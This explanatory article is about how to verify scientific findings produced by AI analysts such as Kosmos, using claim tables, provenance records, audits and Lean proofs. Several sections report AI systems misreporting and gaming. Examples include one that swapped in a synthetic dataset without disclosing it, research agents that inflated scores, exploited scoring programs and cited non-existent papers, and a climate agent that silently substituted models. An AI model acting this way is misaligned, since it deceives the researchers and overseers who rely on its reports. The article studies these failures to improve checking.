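# Verifying AI-generated scientific claims built on data humans cannot cross-check

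## What makes a finding impossible for people to cross-check

AI systems now do a growing share of the data analysis behind scientific claims. Some of these systems, called AI analysts here, choose which measurements to compare, write and run their own code, and report a conclusion. Verifying a finding means checking whether the data support it and whether it holds beyond those data. Scientists have usually checked the first by going back to the measurements, but for some AI-generated findings no single person can do that. The dataset may be too large, or nobody may understand all of it. Part of it may exist only as numbers inside a model, or its owner may refuse to release it.

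*SAGE* (Nasser, Pesantez Borja and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a group of cooperating AI agents that studied bladder cancer using digitised tumour slides, RNA levels and survival times from the same patients. The agents looked for little-explored links in a network of about 41,000 concepts that software had extracted from some 1,650 scientific sources. One hypothesis linked the gene FABP5 to clusters of immune cells visible on the slides. A coding agent then tested it on patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data. Patients with high FABP5 activity and few clusters had significantly worse survival than patients with low activity and many clusters.

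The slide and the RNA profile are two modalities, or kinds of measurement, of the same tumour. The RNA profile is also an example of omics, the measurement of thousands of molecules at once. A pathologist can judge whether the software found real immune clusters, and a molecular biologist can judge whether a role for FABP5 is plausible. But they may both miss a statistical limitation, which is that comparing the two extreme groups cannot distinguish a joint effect from two separate effects that add up.

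### One run of an AI analyst

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, shows how much work can lie behind such a report. The paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version the company released in November 2025. A scientist starts a run with a dataset and an open-ended objective. In one run, the dataset held RNA measurements from single cell nuclei in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months, and the objective was to explain why ageing makes neurons of the entorhinal cortex vulnerable. Tau, a protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease, first accumulates in this region.

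Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks. Data-analysis agents write and run code in notebooks, while literature agents search for and read papers. Summaries of their results go into a "world model", a structured record shared by all agents, which Kosmos queries to set the next cycle's tasks. In the mouse run, an analysis agent found that the gene Atp10a was more active in entorhinal neurons than in comparable neurons elsewhere in the cortex. A literature agent identified the gene's product as a flippase, an enzyme that moves fat molecules from one side of the cell membrane to the other. Further analysis showed that the gene's activity fell with age. Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too.

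From this the AI system proposed that, with fewer flippases, a fat molecule that normally stays on the inside of the neuron's membrane appears on the outside, where it acts as an "eat me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Genes for this kind of removal were more active in the microglia. But the dataset contained only RNA, so the system inferred both the exposed molecule and the removal of neurons without measuring either.

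A run ends with three or four written reports, in which every statement cites a notebook or a publication. These citations form a provenance record, which lets a reader trace each claim back through code and intermediate results to the data. But a run lasts up to 12 hours and on average includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which together involve executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. At that rate, retracing one run completely would take roughly 700 hours, or four months of full-time work.

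Readers also cannot take the report on trust, because independent scientists found about a fifth of the statements in a sample to be wrong. Edison's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), adds that the system is more likely to pursue spurious correlations in longer runs. Edison has since rebuilt the system. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos" and describes its successor as a persistent agent that writes code, reports progress and takes feedback as it works.

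### Four obstacles to checking

The most obvious obstacle is volume. The archive of CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models, holds roughly twenty petabytes. A program reading a gigabyte per second would need about 230 days to read it once. Much of the archive consists of climate fields, which record a quantity across a grid of the Earth over time, such as the daily maximum temperature in every grid cell since 1850. Astronomy datasets are growing too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a training dataset of about 100 terabytes that combines images, spectra and time series. In particle physics, most of the data never reach an archive. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) that later analysis cannot recover what the detectors and their selection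 software failed to keep.

A person can still inspect a random sample of the raw records, the counts and ranges after each processing step, and the code that reduces the data. If 300 randomly chosen records contain no faults, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of all records are faulty, because at a fault rate of 1% a sample that size would be fault-free only about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). But the sample can easily miss an error that affects only a small group of records, such as those from a single weather station or hospital.

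The analysis can also add to the amount of material people must check. The 2025 version of Kosmos could handle only about five gigabytes of data and did poorly on raw images and raw sequencing files, so people had to prepare its data beforehand. In preliminary runs for three of its seven published discoveries, different preparation led to different results. Anyone checking such a finding therefore needs to see the preparation steps as well as the run itself.

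Extra time helps less when the expertise needed to check a finding is divided among different people. In another Kosmos run, on scarring of the heart muscle, Kosmos's statistical analysis and a separate human analysis each flagged 32 proteins, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then attributed the leading result, for a protein called SOD2, to a genetic variant that supposedly disrupts a binding site for a small regulatory RNA, but databases of predicted binding sites show none at that position. A statistician who checked the protein list would have had no reason to doubt the report.

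People can split such a claim at the boundaries between fields, give each part to a specialist, and make someone responsible for how the parts fit together. *PathLoop* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns part of that job to software. The system combines tumour slides with omics data, and a "judgment agent" compares the evidence with a pathology knowledge base of 48 entries and triggers a second look when the evidence is inconsistent. This may well catch a claim that contradicts established pathology. It helps less with a new mechanism, which no knowledge base yet contains.

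Some data are in a form that nobody can read. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents an input. A patch of tumour tissue might become a thousand numbers, none of which has a name. If a model predicts early death from such a list, a pathologist cannot tell from the numbers whether the prediction rests on the tumour or on the way the laboratory stained it. *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* (2026) studied 720 patients with an aggressive brain cancer and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses an embedding as features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can then look at the patches where a feature is strongest and try to name it, though they can name it wrongly. The researchers report that their method exposes possible confounders that would stay hidden in a black-box model. The survival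 signal was also modest. Given one patient who died within 180 days and one who lived beyond 360, the model ranked the two correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another way around the problem is to have the AI analyst write its measures as code, so that a person can read what each one computes. *An agentic framework for autonomous scientific discovery in cancer pathology* (Trost, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SPARK that does this. Its agents proposed ideas about tumour tissue and turned them into 1,115 distinct measures, including the shape of lymphocyte nuclei. The measures still depend on software that first labels the cells, and in the routine slides the label "fibroblast" probably covered other types, such as the cells that line blood vessels.

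Outsiders can check the least when the data are closed. Hospitals protect patient records, and companies protect research that may become a product. White and colleagues describe Kosmos running continuously on drug companies' internal data, on platforms that let little or nothing out. An outsider can at best read the code and the summary tables, ask the owner to run an independent script and release only the totals, or test the claim on public data of the same kind. Even with the code, the outsider has to trust the owner that it ran on the data described. Some developers release much more. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, published the source code of their AI analyst along with the queries and outputs of their featured studies, and the input data "where possible".

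### What the checks hold fixed

Access to the data is not enough to show that a pattern means what the report claims. The pattern may come from a nuisance factor, which is anything that affects the measurements but is not the subject of the claim. If one hospital treats sicker patients and also stains its slides darker, dark slides will be associated with early death even though the stain does not cause it. Grosso and colleagues describe the equivalent in physics, where a program that separates signal from background may learn to exploit a drift in the detector's calibration.

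Analysts use a null model to generate the results they would expect if the claimed effect did not exist, then check whether the pattern still appears. Physicists, for example, simulate collisions without the new particle. Roberts and colleagues used a simpler version. OpenScientist formed hypotheses about a blood cancer from the RNA profiles of 99 patients, and the team then had it test those hypotheses on a scrambled dataset, where it correctly rejected them.

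Leakage occurs when information about the answer reaches a model through its inputs or data preparation, making it look more accurate than it is. In one test, Kosmos recovered the mathematical rules in a preprint on how neurons connect, but the preprint was already online, and the underlying language models might have learned from it in training. Mitchener and colleagues reran the test with models whose training data ended earlier and reproduced the main findings. A similar doubt applies to SAGE, whose agents drew hypotheses from a thousand bladder-cancer papers. Some of those papers may report on the same TCGA patients whose data the agents then used for testing.

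Held-out data are data kept out of the analysis until the claim is final. Roberts and colleagues told OpenScientist to build a survival model from the blood proteins of half of a group of 500 people and test it on the other half. The model correctly predicted which of two people would survive longer about 80% of the time, compared with 62% for a model that used only age and sex. But the second half was not held out by the strict definition, because the agent had the whole file and later re-split the same 500 people a hundred times.

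Researchers use "replication" loosely for several kinds of repetition. Each kind holds something different fixed, so it exposes a different error.

| Check | What stays fixed | What changes | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The data and the analysis | Who or what runs the analysis, and when | Misreported numbers, missing steps, results that vary from run to run |
| Robustness check | The data and the question | Defensible choices such as cut-offs, exclusions and statistical models | A conclusion that depends on one such choice |
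| Replication | The claim | The data, which are new or independent | A fluke of the first sample, or an artefact of one laboratory or cohort |

A Kosmos study of Alzheimer's disease shows why the claim needs exact wording before anyone repeats it. Kosmos reported that proteins of the extracellular matrix, the material around cells, begin to decline at a particular point as tau builds up in neurons. Repeated trials on the same data and two other statistical methods gave consistent support, which makes this a robustness check. The team then found, in an independent RNA dataset, that the matching genes were less active in neurons with tangles than in neurons without them. That supports the decline but doesn't test its timing, the new part of the claim, because comparing two groups can't show when a decline begins.

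Reproduction and robustness checks can miss a fault in the data because they reuse the same data. A replication can miss it too, if the new data share the nuisance factor that produced the first result.

### Why mathematics is different

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI work that people could not evaluate without help. Findings from data that nobody can cross-check are one example of such work.

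Machines can check mathematical proofs in a way that they cannot check empirical findings. Once a theorem and its proof are in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules of inference, even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read or comes from an AI system that nobody understands. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) compares the cost of checking in mathematics and biomedicine. A mathematical candidate can be checked immediately at almost no cost, so AI systems can generate many candidates and keep the ones that work. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question.

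Software can also check part of an empirical finding by rerunning the code and confirming that it produces the reported number. No program can settle whether the analyst has interpreted a measurement correctly. Physicists come closest with simulation, which lets them test a whole analysis under conditions they know exactly. But as Grosso and colleagues warn, if the simulation misdescribes the detector, the error can carry through every later step and lead to a false discovery.

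Another Kosmos run analyzed data from the brains of cooled mice, in which the precursors of nucleotides (the building blocks of RNA and DNA) had become scarcer and the finished nucleotides more plentiful. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making new nucleotides from scratch, because the finished nucleotides did not correlate strongly with the raw materials for new synthesis. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, which does not show how fast a pathway is running. Rerunning the code would reproduce the correlations without revealing this problem. Mitchener and colleagues saw it because they knew what the instrument measures, and they treat this part of the conclusion as unproven.

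## Breaking the report into claims and tracing each to its evidence

Mitchener and colleagues could doubt Kosmos's conclusion about the cooled mice and still accept its measurements, because they judged the two separately. A reader who judges a whole report at once tends to trust its conclusions because its numbers are correct. Checking a report therefore starts with splitting it into single statements. A statement is small enough when one piece of evidence could show it to be false without affecting the others. Sentences that contain "because", "suggesting" or "and therefore" usually need splitting.

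Each statement then gets one of three labels. A data result comes from running code on the dataset, and its evidence is that code and its output. A literature statement repeats a published claim, and its evidence is a passage in a paper. An interpretation combines such statements into a claim that neither the dataset nor any single paper contains. Its evidence is those statements plus the reasoning that connects them, and the checker has to examine both.

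The checker also writes down what observation would refute each statement, ideally before opening the evidence, because people easily accept whatever they find in a notebook. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an independent audit of Kosmos in radiation biology, likewise calls for stating every AI claim in a falsifiable form. If nobody can name an observation that would refute a statement, it is too vague to check as it stands.

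### A paragraph turned into a claim table

The cooled mice were one of three groups in an experiment. Researchers activated brain cells that lower body temperature in two of the groups, then let one cool and kept the other warm by housing it at 36 °C. The third group, a control, had no activation. The paragraph below restates several of Kosmos's statements about these mice in plainer words. It concerns polyunsaturated fats, which keep cell membranes fluid in the cold, and carnosine, a small molecule that protects cells from chemical damage.

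> Polyunsaturated forms made up 31.0% of a major membrane lipid in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm mice. In the warm mice, this share fell steeply as carnosine rose. Carnosine has a specialised role at the membrane, where it binds metals and neutralises products of fat damage other than aldehydes. The shift in fats is an adaptation to cold that could preserve membrane function and supply raw material for protective molecules.

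| Statement | Type | What would refute it | Expert's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The polyunsaturated share was higher in cooled mice than in warm mice | Data result | A recalculation shows no difference beyond chance | None: the expert had to take this as given |
| In warm mice, the share fell steeply as carnosine rose | Data result | A recalculation shows no reliable correlation | Refuted: Kosmos had apparently mixed up values from different mice |
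| Carnosine has a specialised role at the membrane and neutralises non-aldehyde products | Literature statement | Experiments show that it acts mainly elsewhere, or mainly on aldehydes | Refuted: carnosine dissolves in water, and the published evidence concerns aldehydes |
| The shift in fats is an adaptation that could preserve membrane function | Interpretation | The shift is too small to change how fluid the membrane is | Refuted: the control group lay between the other two, and nothing showed that the shift was large enough to matter |
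| The shift supplies raw material for protective molecules | Interpretation | The particular fats that form those molecules did not increase | Open: this needs separate figures for each fat |

The last two rows come from one sentence, and the expert marked the whole sentence as refuted. Splitting the sentence separates a conclusion that has evidence against it from one that nobody has tested. It makes sense to check the first row first, because both interpretations depend on the difference it reports. If that difference disappeared on recalculation, there would be no need to examine them.

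Another of Kosmos's interpretations of the same experiment held up. Betaine, a molecule that helps cells keep their water balance, rose together with carnosine only in the cooled mice. Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activated brain cells. The expert agreed, because the warm mice had the same cells activated but did not show the pattern. This conclusion followed from a comparison the researchers had designed the experiment to make.

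### How many of Kosmos's statements were accurate

These verdicts come from an evaluation in which experts judged 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. Mitchener and colleagues chose the reports as representative and sampled statements from them at random. The experts received the report and the dataset, but not the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. To test a data result, they wrote their own analysis. The numbers did not have to match exactly as long as the central idea held. They checked literature statements by searching for publications. For interpretations, they read a summary of the context, assumed that it was correct and judged whether the inference was reasonable.

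Experts could also answer "unsure". If the statement itself was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This may have helped Kosmos a little, since ordinary readers see only the unclear version.

Mitchener and colleagues give percentages, from which one can work out the counts and the confidence intervals below.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% confidence interval |
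|---|---|---|---|
| Data result | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature statement | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The gap between data results and interpretations is probably real, but it could be anywhere from a few percentage points to about fifty. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the statements as independent. Statements in the same report share data and earlier results, so one mistake can make several false. Three reports are also too few to show how Kosmos performs in other fields.

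A verdict of "supported" can confirm a calculation without showing that the conclusion follows from it. One expert exactly reproduced a correlation that fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and lost statistical significance, once the analysis controlled for a third molecule. But the group had only six mice, so the loss of significance is weak evidence that the link has disappeared.

The figure for interpretations overstates accuracy in another way, because the experts assumed that the underlying statements were true. If an interpretation rests on one data result and one literature statement, and errors occur independently, the chance that both statements and the inference are correct is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%.

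A report usually states its discovery as an interpretation. In the study of ageing neurons, the fall in flippase activity was a data result, and the function of flippases was a literature statement. The claim that microglia remove neurons because those neurons have lost their flippases was an interpretation. Because this idea was new, a checker could not look it up in the literature, and it was not in the dataset either. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos does poorly on interpretations because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also noticed that it tends to make excessively strong claims.

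An average Kosmos discovery consists of 25 claims. At the overall accuracy rate, about five of them would be wrong. The errors may be in harmless asides, or one may be in the result on which everything else depends. A checker who has time for only a few claims should therefore start from the discovery and work back through the claims it relies on.

### What a provenance record must contain

Citations alone did not keep errors out of the Kosmos reports. A citation helps people find an error only if it leads to enough detail to check the claim.

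For a data result, the provenance record needs the exact version of the data files, every preparation step, the code as it ran, the software versions and the raw output. It also needs the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat them. For a literature statement, the record should point to the passage and not just the paper. For an interpretation, it should list the statements the reasoning depends on. The agent that writes the report should not be able to alter any of this afterwards. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes an experimental prototype from Google that keeps the raw output of its tests in a read-only record.

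The record should also cover abandoned work and human choices. In the Alzheimer's study, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles and produced reports after cycles 8 and 35. The researchers preferred the earlier reports because they were more cohesive as a story, and then wrote new titles and summaries for the discoveries. This was not improper, but someone who saw only the edited version could not know that later reports existed or whether they agreed with the earlier ones.

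Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They examined machine-learning projects by two AI research systems for four faults: poor choice of benchmark, leakage, misuse of accuracy measures, and selection of results after seeing the test scores. For each fault, they assembled 200 cases, half of which contained it, and they planted the fault where it was rare or absent. A language model then judged each case, either from the finished paper alone or from the paper together with the logs and code.

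The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, about as often as random guessing, and 74.0% when also given the logs and code. With all three, it caught 78% of the faults, up from 47%, and raised false alarms in 30% of the sound cases, down from 44%. Its accuracy improved most on leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows why the logs matter. An AI system replaced the dataset it had been given with a synthetic one it had made. It noted in the log that this would speed up training or prototyping, but left the substitution out of the paper, so readers could not have discovered it from the paper alone.

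An auditor with a 30% false-alarm rate can only suggest where people should look. If one report in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The model was also fairly small and dated from 2025, and Luo and colleagues did not test human auditors. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the gain from logs could be smaller in practice.

Most developers do not release enough for this kind of audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built on language models. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

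### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

Chain-of-Evidence, the standard behind the Science One Framework, requires a recorded trail from every claim to a source that supports it. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) turned part of this standard into an audit of finished papers and applied it to 75 papers by five AI research systems, including their own, ScientistOne. The papers dealt with five computing problems, such as sending data between cloud regions at the lowest cost. Each problem came with a program that scores solutions.

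The auditors first rerun the submitted code and compare its score with the reported one. One paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the AI system had substituted its own measure. Another paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code achieved 22.79. The writing agent had taken the higher number from a different experiment in the same run.

A second check looks for breaches of the task specification, meaning code that exploits the scoring program instead of solving the problem. The result is decided by a majority vote of five language-model judgments. In one task, the systems had to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. Some solutions raised their score by moving values into the wrong columns, which ruined the table. The scoring program did not detect this because it counted only rows and characters.

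The auditors search scholarly databases for every entry in the bibliography. DeepScientist wrote references from the language model's memory, and 42 of its 201 entries matched no real publication.

The last check compares the method described in the paper with the code. One paper, written by the system AutoResearchClaw, described an algorithm that estimates costs with a fast approximation, but the code ran the full simulation every time. The reported score was within about 3% of the true one, so checking the numbers alone would have raised little suspicion. AutoResearchClaw writes its papers without access to the logic of the code.

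An agent's code can also stop matching the planned method partway through the work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an agent that ran into computing limits after 1% of its training steps and switched to a simpler method. A write-up based on the original plan would describe a method the agent had abandoned.

| System | Score confirmed | Task rules broken | References not found | Method matches code |
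|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on hardware speed. AI Scientist v2 often broke the rules, mainly because its standard instructions did not suit these tasks, so its figures for rule-breaking and for matching code can't be compared with those of the other systems.

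ScientistOne did best overall, but its developers also designed the audit and built the system to meet the same standard. Its clean record on task rules is too favourable, because one of its papers used the column trick, but the audit did not count it since only one of the five judgments flagged it. ScientistOne's one mismatch between method and code was describing a simple routing procedure as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver". In Google's July 2026 announcement, Meng and Pfister wrongly use this phrase as an example of what the competing systems did, a mistake anyone can find by tracing the sentence back to the paper.

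People confirmed every fault the audit flagged in scores, task rules and references, but Meng and colleagues did not estimate how many it missed. The reference search checks whether a cited publication exists, but not whether it supports the sentence citing it. The audit does not check conclusions, although the standard covers them.

A checker can rerun the notebooks behind a finding about tumours or climate, compare every number with the report, and open the cited passages, even though there is no official scoring program to run. The checker can also read the code to see whether the analyst made the exclusions and adjustments that the report describes and used only the data that the task allowed.

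### Scientific arguments as Lean proofs

In November 2026, the chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov proposed using Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to check the reasoning that leads from evidence to a conclusion (*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*). An AI agent proposes a mathematical model, writes down every assumption and derives its answer as a proof that Lean checks. A scientist then reads the assumptions and the conclusion and approves or rejects them.

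One of their tasks was to predict how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Two agents worked on it separately, one running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. Both assumed a room at 20 °C and a rate of heat loss proportional to the difference between coffee and room. That difference falls from 70 to 40 degrees, so the cooling time is

t = (C/G) × ln(70/40) ≈ 0.56 × C/G,

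where C is the heat the cup gives up for each degree it cools, and G is the heat it loses per second for each degree of difference.

The agents chose different values for C and G. The Claude agent ignored the heat stored in the mug itself and calculated about 22 minutes. The GPT agent included that heat, modelled the cup in more detail and calculated 30 to 32 minutes. Lean and the human reviewer accepted both proofs. Each answer follows from its assumptions, but Lean cannot determine which assumptions fit a real cup; that requires temperature measurements.

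Lean had verified only that the time lay between 1,100 and 2,100 seconds, or roughly 18 to 35 minutes. The figure of 22 minutes came from ordinary computer arithmetic, and Lean had not certified it either. A reader therefore has to compare the wording of the answer with the statement Lean checked.

The method reduces how much people have to read. Across four tasks and two agents, the proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and people had to read only 16 to 97 lines. But the lines people had to read contain the scientific judgments, and reviewing them takes knowledge of both the subject and Lean. The tasks were also far simpler than a Kosmos run. Medvedev and colleagues point out a deeper difficulty, that scientists often generalise from observations, and no number of observations proves a general theory. Lean can check such an argument only after someone adds assumptions, such as a probability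 model for the data.

In the flippase argument, an agent would have to assume that losing flippases exposes the "eat me" signal in these particular neurons, and that microglia then remove them. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions. The list of assumptions would be more useful, because it would include the two steps that nobody had measured.

The data also enter a Lean proof as assumptions. If an agent has mixed up values from different mice, as Kosmos apparently did with carnosine, Lean will accept the resulting false correlation as a premise. Errors in reading or matching the data therefore need a separate check.

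## Checking how the data were read, matched and filled in

Mistakes in reading or matching data often produce a plausible but wrong result without causing an error message. When Kosmos apparently mixed up values from different mice, it still reported an ordinary-looking correlation, and an expert discovered the problem only by recalculating it. People make such errors too. Faulty data for Uzbekistan distorted a climate-economics paper that its authors later retracted. An AI agent, however, can repeat the same mistake across a thousand analyses before anyone reviews any of them.

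*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 calculated the water balance (precipitation minus evaporation and runoff) of six river basins. Its script weighted each grid cell by area but ignored that coastal cells are partly sea, where the land model's values are near zero. This pulled the basin averages towards zero by no more than 1–2%. The resulting figure had the right layout, and Zhou and colleagues think it would have passed a visual check. The same omission could cause a much larger error on a small island, where most cells are partly sea.

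### Three incidents with climate agents

In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group had built and run since 2023. They included an incident only if they had noted it at the time or could trace it to a log, a code change or a published result. The catalogue shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

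A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining historical observations with a weather model, which fills the gaps between measurements to produce a complete grid. In one incident, an agent system subtracted a reanalysis of the past from climate models' output for the future and reported the difference as climate change. But some climate models run consistently too warm or too cold, so part of the difference could have come from model bias.

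Suppose a region averaged 15 °C in the reanalysis, and a model with a bias of +1.5 °C gives an average of 16.5 °C for the same years. If the model simulates 2 °C of warming, its future average is 18.5 °C.

| Baseline | Calculation | Reported warming |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | 18.5 − 15.0 | 3.5 °C |
| The same model's simulation of the past | 18.5 − 16.5 | 2.0 °C |

Measuring a model's projected warming against a reanalysis baseline adds the model's bias to the result. If a model projects 2 °C of warming but runs 2 °C too cold, the calculated warming is zero. Averaging several models helps only if their biases offset each other. Using the model's own past as the baseline cancels the bias, provided the bias stays the same over time.

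In the real incident, the error created spurious warming and most of an apparent regional drying. Both datasets were correct and followed the field's conventions, so no check of the files could have found anything wrong. An external reviewer caught the error. A simple comparison of the model's simulation of the past with the reanalysis for the same years would also have caught it, because any consistent gap between the two is a bias that would end up in the result.

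In another incident, ten climate models had been selected for a regional study. Three were high-resolution versions, chosen because they represent the region's mountains. A coarser grid averages peaks and valleys into a single height, which can put rain and snow in the wrong places. In a later session, the agent system replaced these three with their standard-resolution versions and presented the result as coming from "the ten selected models". It mentioned smaller substitutions in footnotes, but not this one. Someone discovered the change only by reading the records of both sessions.

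The third incident concerned an average over the ocean. Grid cells differ in size, so a correct average gives larger cells more weight. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, cell area shrinks towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. This model used an irregular mesh, on which cells at the same latitude can differ greatly in size. The agent found the file listing the cell areas but still weighted the cells by the cosine of the latitude.

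Suppose one large cell covers half of a small sea and has a temperature of 20 °C, while four small cells cover the other half at 10 °C. The true average is 15 °C. The cosine rule weights all five cells almost equally because they are at nearly the same latitude, so it gives (20 + 4 × 10)/5 = 12 °C. In the actual session the result was acceptable, but Kuznetsov and colleagues attribute this to luck with the shape of the mesh. The agent had the information it needed, so better documentation alone would not have prevented the mistake.

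### How often agents make silent errors

Zhou and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory measured how often such errors occur. They set seven tasks on river flow and water balance, each taking 3 to 23 steps. They tested six models released between December 2024 and February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4. Each model attempted every task four times under two conditions. In one, it wrote its own Python script. In the other, it could only choose from 24 tools that experts had prepared, set their options and connect them.

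When a script or workflow crashed, Zhou and colleagues returned the error message to the model and let it try to fix the problem, up to three times. The table shows the results for the 168 runs in each condition.

| Outcome | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repairs | Prepared tools, first attempt | Prepared tools, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 (5%) | 15 | 137 (82%) | 143 |
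| Plausible but wrong | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Visibly wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

A reader sees only the results that look right. When the models wrote their own code, 9 of 36 such results (25%) were correct on the first attempt, and 15 of 81 (19%) were correct after repairs. The repairs made the code run but usually left or introduced errors that didn't crash it. With the prepared tools, about 95% of the results that looked right were correct, both before and after repairs.

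The gap between 5% and 82% probably exaggerates the benefit of restricting a model to tools. The models writing their own code had to produce a complete script without running anything, while the tools already contained most of the solution. An anonymous referee of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (2026) asked in September whether both groups could have used the same tools, which would have made the comparison fairer. The referee also questioned the requirement that a correct output match a reference file bit for bit. Rounding could make a scientifically equivalent calculation fail that test. However, Zhou and colleagues traced 24 of the 27 silent errors on the first attempt to units, averaging or choice of method, so rounding is unlikely to explain most of them.

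Asking a second model to check the first would often have given false reassurance, because different models made the same mistake. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow by month before looking for extremes, which smooths the extremes away.

Prepared tools can also fail silently. If the reference answers came from the same tools, as the referee suspected, an error in a tool would appear in both and go unnoticed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a database that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which an agent then describes as "the records".

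*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on 403 tasks that combine climate grids, satellite images, maps and simulations. The models tested were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a range of smaller open-weight models. Each numerical answer had to fall within a set tolerance of the reference value.

According to the abstract, more than 84% of numerical answers were outside tolerance for all models. Kuznetsov and colleagues repeat this, but the detailed results do not quite support it. In those results, 84.6% is the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks that involved a number outside tolerance. Over all tasks, that model scored 22.9% for answers within tolerance, so about 77% were wrong or missing. Its score was still the highest, ahead of GPT-5.5's 21.0%.

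The agents were better at choosing tools than at using them. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks, 27.5% involved a wrong tool, and the most common faults were wrong settings, such as the region or period, and wrong numbers. Across models, the correlation between measures of tool use and answer accuracy was only 0.19 to 0.36. A checker who sees that an agent called sensible tools in a sensible order therefore still knows little about whether the number is right. Some answers marked wrong may be defensible, though, because the reference values come from one workflow that the models did not see.

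Completing a task is even weaker evidence. *CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system completed all 85 test tasks, meaning that it produced a report each time. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which another data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent returned a normal-looking answer and gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the error rates are probably out of date, but newer agents still make the same type of error. *CompMat-Bench* (October 2026) tested recent agents on simulations of materials. Of 50 failed multi-step runs, 38 failed because of a scientific error rather than a software problem. In nine runs, the agent carried on after an intermediate program printed results that an experienced researcher would have recognised as abnormal. *EpiBench* (2026) found similar errors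 with molecular data when it tested agents on epigenomics, the study of chemical changes that affect which genes are active. Agents used the wrong unit, statistic or layer of the data, and sometimes reported a familiar mechanism from the literature when the files supported a different answer.

Comparing the code with a written specification can reveal errors that produce no warning. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) describes a medical-imaging project in which three defects produced wrong results even though every job finished normally. One defect lowered the accuracy scores, but not enough to look suspicious. Ten reviewers who had only the specification and the code found it.

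### When generated values become evidence

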